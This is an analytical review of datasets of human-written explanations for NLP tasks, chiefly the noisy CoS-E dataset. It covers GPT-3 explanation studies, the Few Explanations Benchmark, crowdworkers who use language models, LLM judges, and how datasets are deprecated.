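The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct answer because they had found in pilot studies that they could not fairly judge an explanation of an answer they disagreed with. This made GPT-3's task easier than that of WT5, which had to explain its own answers. When GPT-3 had to choose the answers itself, it got only 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 46% of the SNLI pairs right.

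The pool of examples had two versions, one with the datasets' own explanations and one with explanations the researchers had carefully written themselves. One example is a question about what a cat can do, given that it can't talk. The CoS-E explanation for "meow" is "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal", and the researchers wrote "A cat can meow as a way to vocalize".

### What the raters preferred

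Three Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualifying exam judged each pair of explanations, which they saw alongside the item and its correct answer. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between workers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). The last three rows use a filter described below.

| Examples in GPT-3's prompt | Opponent | Preferred the dataset | Tie | Preferred GPT-3 | Alpha |
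|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | CoS-E | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 0.5 |
| From the dataset | ECQA | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% | 0.2 |
| From the dataset | e-SNLI | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% | 0.3 |
| By the researchers | CoS-E | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% | 0.5 |
| By the researchers | ECQA | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 0.4 |
| By the researchers | e-SNLI | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% | 0.2 |
| By the researchers, with filter | CoS-E | 2.9% | 3.6% | 93.5% | 0.25 |
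| By the researchers, with filter | ECQA | 19.9% | 10.0% | 70.1% | 0.05 |
| By the researchers, with filter | e-SNLI | 49.9% | 6.9% | 43.2% | 0.14 |

On every dataset, raters who compared GPT-3's two sets of explanations directly preferred the ones based on the researchers' examples to the ones based on the dataset's own. The margins were 79.6% to 6.9% for CoS-E, 74.7% to 15.9% for ECQA and 42.4% to 30.8% for e-SNLI. With CoS-E examples in its prompt, GPT-3 sometimes wrote "rivers flow trough valleys", including the misspelling. This shows that a model can pick up junk text from CoS-E, which the WT5 experiment had made likely but not shown.

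The researchers used their own explanations only as examples. Raters did not compare them with GPT-3's, so we can't tell from the study whether GPT-3 explains as well as a careful person.

Wiegreffe and colleagues write that, when prompted with their examples, GPT-3 produced an explanation at least as good as the human one more than half the time on all three datasets. For e-SNLI the figure is 50.4%, but ties count for both explanations, and the human one was at least as good as GPT-3's 59.3% of the time.

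### Choosing among five candidates

A preference shows only which of two explanations is better, so the researchers also asked whether each was acceptable. All three raters accepted just 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations for CommonsenseQA and 31.5% for SNLI.

They then had GPT-3 write four more explanations per item, choosing words with some randomness. These were worse on average, with all three raters accepting 25.1% of them for CommonsenseQA and 11.3% for SNLI. But all three accepted at least one of the five explanations for 79.5% of the CommonsenseQA items and 51.2% of the SNLI items, so the problem was to identify which one.

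The researchers trained a filter to choose among generated explanations. Crowdworkers gave three yes-or-no judgments on each of about 5,000 explanations per task, and the researchers used these to train T0, a 3-billion-parameter model, to predict the verdict from the question, answer and explanation. At test time, T0 scored the five candidates and returned the best. Workers earned $0.20 for judging five explanations, so the judgments for one task, including the test items, cost about $750 before fees (our calculation), far less than it would cost to have people write thousands of explanations.

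The table shows how often each way of choosing led to an explanation that all three raters accepted.

| Way of choosing | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| The candidate GPT-3 considered most probable | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| Filter that saw only the explanation | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| Full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |
| Perfect choice | 82.0% | 52.4% |

When an acceptable candidate existed, the filter found one about 73% of the time (our calculation). It still failed on 40% of the CommonsenseQA items and 61% of the SNLI items. Most of the SNLI failures occurred because GPT-3 had written no explanation that all three raters accepted, which was the case for nearly half the pairs. A second group of workers, whose judgments were not used in training, accepted 35.0% of the filter's SNLI choices, so the filter had not merely learned the first group's preferences.

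The filter without access to the question did surprisingly well. Raters seem to have accepted or rejected many explanations for qualities visible in the text alone, such as grammar. Acceptability had a 0.31 correlation with grammaticality but only a 0.05 correlation with whether the explanation added new information, the quality Sun and colleagues had looked for in CoS-E. The explanations selected by the full filter added information more often than those they replaced, but they were less grammatical and, for CommonsenseQA, less often true.

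Even unanimous acceptance could be a low standard. In one SNLI pair, an officer stands to the left of a large structure, and the hypothesis is that an officer enjoys coffee in a shop. The filter chose an explanation that begins "An officer in a structure standing to one side" and says this is not the same as enjoying coffee. All three raters accepted it, although it puts the officer in the structure instead of to its left.

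### Which humans GPT-3 beat

The CoS-E and ECQA comparisons used the same 250 questions. When prompted with the researchers' examples, GPT-3 won 78.9% of the judgments against CoS-E's explanations but only 45.7% against ECQA's. It therefore did better than CoS-E's human writers, but not ECQA's. The same caution applies to WT5, because the human explanations it outscored were also written by CoS-E's workers.

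CoS-E explanations are easy to improve on. For a question about the result of applying for a job, the CoS-E explanation is "being employed applying for job". GPT-3 wrote "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." All three raters preferred GPT-3's version, although it just restates the answer and adds an irrelevant remark. Two of the three also preferred it to the ECQA explanation, which at least mentions the interview that comes between applying and being hired.

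The study put ECQA at a disadvantage because raters did not see the wrong options, so they could not appreciate the part of each ECQA explanation that rules those options out. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge a "slight bias" against ECQA, but the bias may be larger than that, since refuting the wrong options was one of the dataset's main purposes. The 70.1% preference for filtered GPT-3 explanations over ECQA is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 had surpassed ECQA's writers. Raters also hardly agreed on which items GPT-3 had won (alpha of 0.05). The overall preference could still be real, for instance if each rater liked the shorter text about 70% of the time.

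*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) criticizes such either-or judgments as too coarse to show what makes one explanation better, and proposes scoring attributes separately. GPT-3 looked less impressive when scored this way. It beat the human writers on grammar, but its average score for adding new information, where 1 was the best possible, was 0.1 on both tasks, compared with 0.6 for the human explanations in ECQA and 0.2 for those in e-SNLI.

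Newer models do better on some of these attributes. In *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), which is about explaining odd outcomes in images, specificity averaged 2.29 out of 5 for human explanations, 3.46 for generated ones, and 3.63 for human explanations that GPT-4o had rewritten. The human explanations were more diverse than the generated ones, and the rewriting was meant to keep that diversity while making them more precise.

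### Generated explanations as training data

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) uses GPT-3.5 to write training explanations for 18 datasets because human-written ones are costly. It keeps only the explanations that lead to the correct answer.

Generated explanations need cleaning too. Checking only that an explanation leads to the right answer is a weak filter, since a bad reason can precede a right answer. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) tests this check on misinformation detection. Models trained on every generated explanation that passed did worse than models trained on a more carefully filtered set about a third of the size.

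*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) compares generated explanations with human ones. GPT-4o mini and three open models generated explanations for 840 e-SNLI pairs and 750 health claims from HealthFC, a fact-checking dataset. The researchers then tested two kinds of classifier. Four small BERT-type models received the explanations in both training and testing, while three large language models received them only in testing. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with using no explanations. We calculated the human column from the differences the paper reports.

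| Task and classifier | Human explanations | Generated explanations |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, small trained models | +29.0 | +8.3 to +19.4 |
| e-SNLI, large language models | +15.5 | −15.5 to −7.1 |
| HealthFC, small trained models | +2.7 | +3.7 to +7.0 |
| HealthFC, large language models | −9.0 | −7.6 to +5.2 |

On e-SNLI, generated explanations helped the small models, but even the best set gave only two-thirds of the benefit of the human ones. Label leakage probably explains much of this gap. The e-SNLI workers were free to reveal the label, and a classifier can usually recover it from their explanations alone. The generators were instructed not to hint at it "in any form".

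An explanation that follows this instruction and avoids revealing the label may suggest a wrong one. In one pair labelled entailment, a man leans against a pay phone while reading a paper, and the hypothesis is that he is standing and holding a newspaper. The e-SNLI worker wrote that if he is reading a paper, he is reading a newspaper. Gemma 2, one of the open models, wrote that the paper "could be a newspaper". A classifier would reasonably take "could be" as a sign of a neutral pair.

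Two other results fit the same account. The large language models weren't trained on the explanations and presumably already knew that people read newspapers, yet the human explanations raised their accuracy by 15.5 points. Human explanations lost their advantage on HealthFC, where they summarize medical evidence instead of arguing for a label. But the study didn't test how well a classifier predicts the label from the explanation alone, which would have shown how much each kind reveals it.

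Dhaini and colleagues (2026) put explanations only in the solved examples of a prompt, so they could not leak the answer being tested. Average accuracy on e-SNLI was 72.6% with human explanations and 70.1% with GPT-4o-mini's. The human lead shrank to 2.5 points, as we would expect if leakage had caused most of the earlier gap. This doesn't prove that it did, because accuracy was 72.4% without any explanations. Human explanations added only 0.2 points here, so there was little benefit to lose by replacing them.

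Explanations by o3-mini, a model built for reasoning, lowered accuracy on e-SNLI to 60.8%, although on ECQA they did slightly better than the human ones. How well a model solves problems is thus a poor guide to how useful its explanations are as examples. Both generators are well behind the best models of 2026, which may give different results.

### Crowdworkers who use language models

Hiring people no longer guarantees that people write the explanations. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) had Mechanical Turk workers summarize medical abstracts and used keystrokes and a text classifier to estimate how many used a language model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. Xu and Malkin (*A Penny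 for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran a survey about drones on both platforms and flagged people who copied questions and pasted outside text, or who admitted using AI.

| Date | Platform | Task | Estimated use of language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summaries | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific | Summaries | 33–35% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Survey | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Survey | 83.7% |

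The methods differ, so the table doesn't show a trend on either platform. The 2025 figures come from about 50 people each, and some who admitted to using AI may have been clicking at random. But the difference between the platforms is too large to be chance. The workers for CoS-E and e-SNLI came from Mechanical Turk and wrote their explanations in 2018 and 2019, before such AI models were widely available.

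None of these tasks asked for explanations, and a worker might not bother using a chatbot to write a single sentence. But in the drone survey, some workers suspected of using one answered the question "What's the shape of a red ball?" with a full sentence about its typically spherical shape.

It is difficult to stop crowdworkers from using language models. On Prolific, directly asking workers not to use them and showing the text as an image lowered the estimated rate of use from 27.6% to 15.9%. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting for a group on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of the responses were useless, with the same kind of noise that is common in CoS-E. For example, one person answered a question about data policies with "traffic jam".

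A dataset of generated explanations would have fewer nonsensical ones, but also less of the legitimate variation that researchers want to capture when they collect several per item. In the Prolific study, summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept more of the essential keywords than human ones (40.1% against 31.2%), but they were also much more alike, with a homogeneity score of 45.6% against 27.1%. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) reports the same tendency in explanations of inference items, with an average similarity of 0.34 among human explanations and 0.42 to 0.44 among generated ones.

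It would also be a poor standard for scoring models. If workers paste in text from GPT-4o, a similarity score partly measures how much a model writes like GPT-4o, so related models score higher on those items whether or not they explain better. The pasted text in CoS-E was easy to find, but fluent explanations that differ from item to item would pass every check Rajani and colleagues used, as well as a search for duplicates.

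*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowdworkers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed model-written responses. Most of the 44 removed or labelled them, but six kept them without special treatment. The share who received such responses is probably higher than 44%, since the others may have missed them or not looked.

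### Language models as judges of explanations

Researchers can also replace human raters with automated judges. *ExCritique* was informed by interviews with nine researchers and practitioners. The five from industry said that automated judges are almost always the default for open-ended text, because teams need quick results and human ratings are rarely feasible. An associate professor described a compromise in which researchers collect human ratings for a small subset and compare them with the automated scores.

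The people who use these scores find them hard to trust. One said that "the most important issue is making sense of the score". Another said their team only reads a sample of examples, which is "not very satisfactory". Three of the nine had never evaluated explanations directly and spoke from experience with similar tasks, such as translation.

Automated judges can work well when the question is clear. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), three of them gave yes-or-no verdicts on 60 explanations of forecasts and matched the human majority 91.7% to 93.3% of the time. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) also finds good agreement between judges and people on whether an explanation of a software failure identifies the cause. Agreement was lower on brevity, and the judges passed explanations more readily than people did.

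Judging is harder when the criteria are vaguer. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* finds no significant correlation between three judges and a user study. Two of the judges still agreed closely with each other on which explanations were trustworthy (correlation 0.86), so agreement between judges is not evidence that they agree with people.

A plausible explanation can also make a wrong answer look right. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with 14 models that judged answers to questions about images. Each judge saw the image, the question and an answer, with or without an explanation by GPT-5.4 mini. There were 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones.

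| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary justifications misled the judges as much as ones designed to persuade. The judges accepted more wrong answers but also more right ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and a researcher who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

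Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability from its leniency. Let *w* be the share of wrong answers a judge rejects and *r* the share of right answers it rejects, and let *z* convert a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Ability is *z*(*w*) − *z*(*r*), and strictness is half of *z*(*w*) + *z*(*r*). From the average rates, we calculate that a plain justification raises ability only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers strictness from −0.46 to −0.84. The explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers without noticeably changing how well they told right from wrong.

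The judges responded to the content of the explanation, becoming slightly stricter with generic text and much stricter with an explanation taken from a different item. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although they misled Luna on a second dataset. Warning the judges, or having them solve the question first, gave limited and inconsistent protection.

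These judges rated answers, so the study doesn't directly measure how well they rate explanations. But a judge deciding whether an explanation justifies an answer also needs to notice when the answer is wrong, and the explanations made the judges less likely to notice.

Human raters share this weakness to a lesser degree. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, had people rate the plausibility of CommonsenseQA answers from 1 to 5. When GPT-4o argued for a wrong answer, the answer's average rating rose by 0.45 points. Language models' ratings rose by about twice as much. Arguments for right answers lowered the human ratings by 0.44, perhaps because defending something obvious makes it seem doubtful.

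People can also prefer explanations that are false. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), human raters preferred a type of explanation whose claims about the user's tastes and how the system worked could not have been correct, while the model judges preferred explanations based on the user's actual history. Both groups rated longer texts higher.

This makes checking a judge against people less useful. One practitioner in the *ExCritique* interviews said, "if the score is aligned with my judgment, then I trust it." But the judge and the person will also agree when a fluent explanation has misled them both.

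## The Few Explanations Benchmark: excluding CoS-E and reporting it anyway

Marasović and colleagues knew that CoS-E was noisy when they built the Few Explanations Benchmark (FEB), which tests whether a model can learn to explain its answers from 48 examples. They left CoS-E out and advised against using it, but reported results on it in an appendix because other researchers were still using it.

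### Choosing the datasets

The Few Explanations Benchmark draws on the list of free-text datasets in the review by Wiegreffe and Marasović, which also counted the pasted explanations in CoS-E. To qualify, a dataset needed text as input, a fixed set of possible answers, human explanations of one to three simple sentences, and enough items for 48 training and 350 test examples. Five datasets qualified, and four went into the benchmark: e-SNLI, ECQA, ComVE and SBIC, where the task is to decide whether a post is offensive. In one ComVE item, a model must recognise that cleaning a stove with a mop makes less sense than cleaning it with a cleaner. The reference explanation is "A mop is too large to clean the stove."

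Two of the four datasets needed changes. From ECQA, the researchers took only the statements that support the right answer, because the other datasets don't explain why wrong answers are wrong. This also shortened ECQA's references, whose length is a problem for automatic scoring. SBIC had no explanations in sentence form. Its annotators had recorded which group a post targets and which stereotype it implies, and the researchers turned these notes into sentences such as "This post is offensive because it implies that women can't drive". Every inoffensive post got the same sentence, "This post does not imply anything offensive." Unlike the sentence about rivers in CoS-E, it is true of the posts it describes, but it explains very little.

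Marasović and colleagues called CoS-E, the fifth dataset, "too noisy to be useful" for training or evaluating self-rationalization, citing the WT5 experiment. Their verdict is well supported for evaluation but harder to defend for training, because Yao and colleagues later found that CoS-E explanations do help models trained on them. Still, noise is a bigger worry with so few examples. By our calculation, a random draw of 48 explanations from version 1.11 would include about five copies of the three best-known pasted strings.

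### How raters judged the references

For each of four models, the researchers took 360 items that the model had answered correctly. Three Mechanical Turk workers per item judged whether the model's explanation and the reference explanation each justified the answer. A "yes" scored 100, a "weak yes" 67, a "weak no" 33 and a "no" 0. The workers rated the references alongside every model, so each reference score below is the average of four rounds. The 3B model is a version of T5 with about 3 billion parameters.

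| Dataset | References | GPT-3 | 3B model | Kappa for references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 77.4 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 0.63 |
| ECQA | 70.9 | 45.1 | 34.2 | 0.45 |
| ComVE | 77.2 | 42.2 | 33.4 | 0.55 |
| SBIC | 79.8 | 72.7 | 64.2 | 0.67 |

SBIC ranks first only because of the fixed sentence it uses for inoffensive posts. Its references scored 94.7 on those posts and 64.9 on offensive ones, which is lower than any other dataset's overall score. The e-SNLI average also combines very different scores, from 63.5 for entailment to 87.9 for neutral pairs. The low entailment score fits the audit by Camburu and colleagues, who found the most errors in explanations of entailment.

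ECQA, the recommended replacement for CoS-E, has the lowest score and the lowest agreement. Kappa was 0.12 for GPT-3's explanations of ECQA answers. For the reference explanations, the researchers report 0.45 in their results table but 0.34 in their discussion. They leave the cause of these low results to future work, but a difference in procedure may have contributed. On the other datasets, workers had to choose the correct answer before rating explanations. The researchers dropped this step for ECQA because they could not teach workers to pick the most likely of several likely answers, so some workers may have rated explanations of answers they disagreed with.

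Careless rating is another possible cause. In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) had workers rate model-generated explanations for CoS-E questions, and at first got a kappa of 0.06. Many workers were just clicking "yes". The researchers then hid two explanations of obvious quality in every batch of ten and threw out any batch in which a worker misjudged either one, and kappa rose to 0.34. ECQA's references might look better or worse under the same check, so 70.9 is a rough figure.

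Nobody rated the CoS-E references for FEB, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence of how much worse they are than the ones it kept.

### Separating BERTScore from accuracy

FEB's automatic measure is BERTScore, with one adjustment: an explanation of a wrong answer gets zero. A model's reported score is therefore

accuracy × average BERTScore on the items it answered correctly.

Dividing the reported score by accuracy gives the second factor, which concerns explanations. We calculated the ratios in this table ourselves.

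| Model | CoS-E: accuracy | CoS-E: BERTScore | CoS-E: ratio | ECQA: accuracy | ECQA: BERTScore | ECQA: ratio | ECQA: plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 58.3 | 50.4 | 0.864 | 41.4 | 36.7 | 0.886 | 25.5 |
| Large | 69.4 | 60.1 | 0.866 | 57.2 | 51.0 | 0.892 | 30.3 |
| 3B | 75.4 | 65.3 | 0.866 | 65.9 | 59.0 | 0.895 | 34.2 |
| GPT-3 | 68.4 | 59.5 | 0.870 | 60.6 | 54.4 | 0.898 | 45.1 |

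On ECQA, the 3B model's reported BERTScore is 4.6 points higher than GPT-3's, but raters scored GPT-3's explanations 10.9 points higher for plausibility. The 3B model's BERTScore is higher because it answers more questions correctly. When the scores are divided by accuracy, GPT-3 leads by about a quarter of a point, which could be entirely due to rounding in the published figures. The plausibility difference is too large to be chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 15 points (our calculation).

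In BERTScore's favour, the ratio ranks the four models in the same order as the raters did on ECQA, e-SNLI and ComVE. On SBIC, however, the base model has the highest ratio and the lowest plausibility. Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so a small difference can be real, but detecting one takes a large number of items.

Jang and colleagues got a similar result on CoS-E itself. Their raters scored WT5-Base at 55 out of 100 and CAGE at 43, while the BERTScores were 86.3 and 85.1.

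The ratio is about 3 points lower for CoS-E than for ECQA. Noisy references would have this effect, but so might differences in style or length. Taken alone, however, the reported scores suggest that the 3B model explains itself better on CoS-E, which the benchmark excluded, than on ECQA (65.3 versus 59.0).

This is probably because the CoS-E questions had fewer options. Neither caption in the appendix gives the version, but with the least effective prompt, the base model got 34.3% on CoS-E and 22.3% on ECQA, which is close to chance for three and five options respectively. If the appendix does use the three-option version 1.0, its warning cites criticism of a different version, since both studies it mentions found their examples in version 1.11.

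### A warning in the caption

Both appendix tables with CoS-E results carry the disclaimer "We do not support using CoS-E in the future given the reported issues". The captions cite the WT5 experiment and the review, and add that ECQA is now available.

This compromise is defensible because a researcher with a model trained on CoS-E would otherwise have had nothing in FEB to compare it with, and might have ignored both the benchmark and its advice. Readers often go straight to the tables, so a caption is a better place for a warning than a footnote. The benchmark's averages also exclude the CoS-E results.

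But printing a score gives other researchers a number to beat, and the disclaimer in the caption is easy to lose when someone copies that number into another paper's results table. It is also odd that the researchers reported BERTScore, which depends entirely on the references they had just called too noisy, and left out the human ratings that would have shown whether it meant anything. At the rate they paid, ratings for CoS-E would have cost $108 per model before fees (our calculation), though they had little reason to spend money on a dataset they wanted people to abandon.

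The appendix may also contain a mistake. For what appears to be the same base model and prompt, one table lists an accuracy of 60.0 and a BERTScore of 48.6, and the other lists 58.3 and 50.4, so anyone who wants a baseline has to guess which row to use. The ratio of BERTScore to accuracy is 0.81 for the first pair and 0.86 or 0.87 for every other CoS-E result.

Reporting accuracy alone would have been a better compromise. It would have given CoS-E users a point of comparison without suggesting that the references could be used to evaluate explanations.

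### Who went on using CoS-E

Some researchers responded to the noise by changing versions. Hase and colleagues had already chosen version 1.0 in 2020, and their footnote about duplicates links to an issue filed in Salesforce's repository, where anyone who looked could have learned of the problem.

In *You Can Do Better! If You Elaborate the Reason When Making Prediction*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2021) tested their model on both versions because the later one was noisy. They also found many meaningless explanations in version 1.0, including one that calls an option the best "because they have to be more true". This contradicts Wiegreffe and colleagues' view that the earlier version was free of such problems.

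Later users were less cautious. In 2023, Jang and colleagues used version 1.0 of CoS-E without mentioning noise. *Situated Natural Language Explanations*, from the same year, took its BLEU references from what appears to be version 1.11, and its description of the data doesn't mention noise either. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) listed CoS-E among eight benchmark datasets, next to ECQA.

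| Work | Version of CoS-E | Use | Comment on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues, 2020 | 1.0 | Measuring whether explanations help a simulator | Version 1.0 is better |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | Both | Comparing accuracy | Both versions contain bad explanations |
| Marasović and colleagues, 2021 | Probably 1.0 | Accuracy and BERTScore in an appendix | Others should stop using it |
| Jang and colleagues, 2023 | 1.0 | Finding contradictory explanations | None |
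| *Situated Natural Language Explanations*, 2023 | 1.11, judging by its size | BLEU references | None where it describes the data |
| Bilal and colleagues, 2025 | Not given | Recommended benchmark | None where they describe the dataset |

Six works are too few to establish a trend, and they are not a random sample. They do show that researchers can miss published criticism even in papers they cite. Both of the 2023 papers cite the review that documents the pasted explanations. Jang and colleagues also cite the FEB paper, but for its figures on rater agreement.

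How much the noise matters depends on how the dataset is used. Jang and colleagues changed the wrong options in a question and checked whether the model's new explanation contradicted its earlier one. In one case, CAGE first generated the explanation that a stove heats the room, then, after the change, that a stove heats the outside. The test compares two explanations from the same model, so bad reference explanations can't distort it directly, although the models were trained on CoS-E to generate explanations.

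Their appendix is more open to criticism because it compares results from different versions of CoS-E. They trained their own WT5-Base and report that it did better on CoS-E than the original, with 65.3% accuracy against 59.4% and a BLEU score of 7.3 against 4.6. But Narang and colleagues had tested the original on the five-option version. Li and colleagues list 66.1% accuracy for WT5-Base on version 1.0, so the new model was probably no better than the old one.

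Li and colleagues also make a misleading comparison. The "Human" row in their results gives 80.1% on version 1.11, but this is the accuracy of a model that reads human explanations. People get 88.9% on the CommonsenseQA questions. Li and colleagues' own model scored 80.8%, and they attribute its narrow lead over the "Human" row to the meaningless explanations in CoS-E. Their model used a different language model as its classifier, which could explain the lead just as well.

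*Situated Natural Language Explanations* takes its references from the first 1,000 training questions. If the sentence about rivers is spread evenly through the training set, we estimate that about 42 of these references contain only that sentence. The study had models explain answers to a busy reader and to one who wants detail. For the two larger models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Cohere's Command, the explanations for busy readers got higher BLEU scores. We would expect this with references that average seven words, whether or not the shorter explanations are better. The study uses BLEU as one of eight descriptive measures and does not rank the models by it, which limits how much the poor references affect its conclusions.

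The survey by Bilal and colleagues could do more harm because newcomers use surveys to choose datasets. They illustrate CoS-E with a question it "might" contain, about why someone would wear sunglasses, and the "detailed explanation" that sunglasses protect the eyes from bright sunlight. A reader would not guess from this example how many of the real explanations are nonsense.

### What the download pages tell users

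The main download sources for CoS-E have no warning about its problems, so people who haven't read the papers may not learn of them. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "cos_e"* offers both versions, but its sections on biases and "Other Known Limitations" are empty. The sample item for each version is a placeholder with the explanation "this is open-ended", so the card contains no real explanations. TensorFlow offers only version 1.11, so users who know about the problem can't switch versions there.

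Salesforce's repository still has a brief note that the raw files are noisy. Salesforce has archived the repository, so nobody can add a clearer warning or report a new problem there unless the company reopens it.

### Should researchers retire CoS-E?

Retiring CoS-E would mean no longer using it for new training or evaluation, and advising others against using it. It would not require deleting the files.

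The best reason to retire CoS-E is that its references produce misleading scores. A researcher who gets an unexpected accuracy can check the answers, but can't tell from a BLEU score of 5 that the reference was about rivers. The confusion between versions shows that even experts have trouble using the dataset correctly.

Using CoS-E also wastes effort. Hase and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and the WT5 team each had to work out what was wrong with its explanations. Anyone who starts with CoS-E today must either repeat this work or find the papers that have already done it.

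ECQA covers the same questions and can substitute for CoS-E. It is not ideal, because its explanations are long and agreement among its raters is weak. But Marasović and colleagues showed that researchers can use only the part of each explanation that supports the right answer, which makes it a closer match for CoS-E. ECQA's remaining faults are a reason to improve it or collect something better, but not to go back to CoS-E.

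The need to compare new models with years of published results is a weaker reason to keep using CoS-E than it seems. Researchers can compare accuracy on five-option questions using CommonsenseQA itself, without the explanations. They shouldn't trust the old scores for explanation quality, so comparing new models with those scores has little meaning.

Replication is a better argument for keeping the files available. Anyone checking what Rajani and colleagues found needs the explanations they used, including the bad ones, and so does anyone checking a study that criticizes the dataset. The files can stay available after the dataset is retired.

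CoS-E is also useful for studying noise because so many people have documented its faults. Jiang and colleagues could test their measure of explanation quality by checking that it ranked CoS-E well below ECQA, since a measure that doesn't is probably flawed. Sun and colleagues sorted all 1,221 validation explanations by hand, which gives researchers labelled examples of useful and useless explanations for testing filters. This work should continue, and a sensible policy would make an exception for it.

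The exception should not extend to training in general, because the accuracy gains require a human explanation for each new question, and real users don't provide one.

### BeerAdvocate: withdrawn but still in use

Even withdrawing a dataset does not necessarily end its use. Researchers use BeerAdvocate, a collection of beer reviews, to test highlights. Each review has separate ratings for qualities such as appearance and aroma. A model learns to pick out the words that justify one of these ratings, and researchers compare them with the words that people have marked.

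The reviews come from the BeerAdvocate website. *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (2013) collected them with a crawler, a program that copies web pages, and shared them. According to Stanford's *Web data* page, the collection had 1,586,259 reviews by 33,387 users, but "As per request from BeerAdvocate the data is no longer available." The page gives no date or reason for the request. BeerAdvocate may have objected to the redistribution of its content or its users' information, but this is a guess. Nothing on the page suggests a problem with the data's quality.

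The withdrawal had little visible effect on research. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) uses the reviews and notes that readers must first ask the original authors for permission. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) calls the beer datasets the most important in its field and says nearly all previous research used them. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the data without mentioning the withdrawal. Newcomers who can't obtain the reviews can't check its reported result, in which its method's highlights for appearance overlap with the human ones by 72.7 out of 100, compared with 67.1 for the best earlier method it tested.

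BeerAdvocate has its own faults, which the withdrawal did not address. Only 13 of the 936 reviews with human highlights for appearance are negative, so the test hardly measures how well a method explains a bad rating. The raw reviews also contain spurious correlations, meaning that words about one quality can predict the rating of another. Lei and others released a cleaned version in 2016, and researchers now choose between the two. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* uses the cleaned version because it needs data without such correlations. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* uses the original because it studies them. The argument for keeping CoS-E to study noise is the same, but the researchers using BeerAdvocate explain which version they need and why.

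BeerAdvocate is hard to obtain for reasons unrelated to its highlights, while CoS-E is free to download despite its noisy explanations. Researchers kept using both datasets, partly because earlier papers had.

### Procedures for deprecating a dataset

Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) found that several deprecated datasets had continued to circulate. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, they proposed a six-part framework for a more orderly process and called for a central repository to archive datasets and record changes to their status.

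The second column below is our application to CoS-E.

| Part of the framework | What it could mean for CoS-E |
|---|---|
| Risk | A notice that the explanations are unsafe as references, with the counts of pasted text |
| Mitigation of impact | A pointer to ECQA, with a note that scores on the two are not comparable |
| Appeal | A way for researchers to argue that a particular use is still sound |
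| Timeline | A date after which new papers should not report explanation scores on it |
| Protocol after deprecation | Continued access for replication and for research on noise |
| Publication checks | Reviewers ask authors who use it for the version and a reason |

By this standard, Stanford's notice about BeerAdvocate is incomplete because it gives no reason, no timeline, and no guidance for people who already have a copy. The FEB captions cover more of the framework, since they refer to the reasons and name a replacement, but FEB's authors had no control over the dataset.

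Salesforce could issue a notice for CoS-E by reopening its repository. Hugging Face and TensorFlow could reach more people by adding a warning of a few sentences to their own pages, without anyone having to agree that the dataset should be removed. Publication checks would give reviewers more work, but a reviewer who asked which version was used would probably have caught the mistaken comparison with WT5 in the paper by Jang and colleagues.
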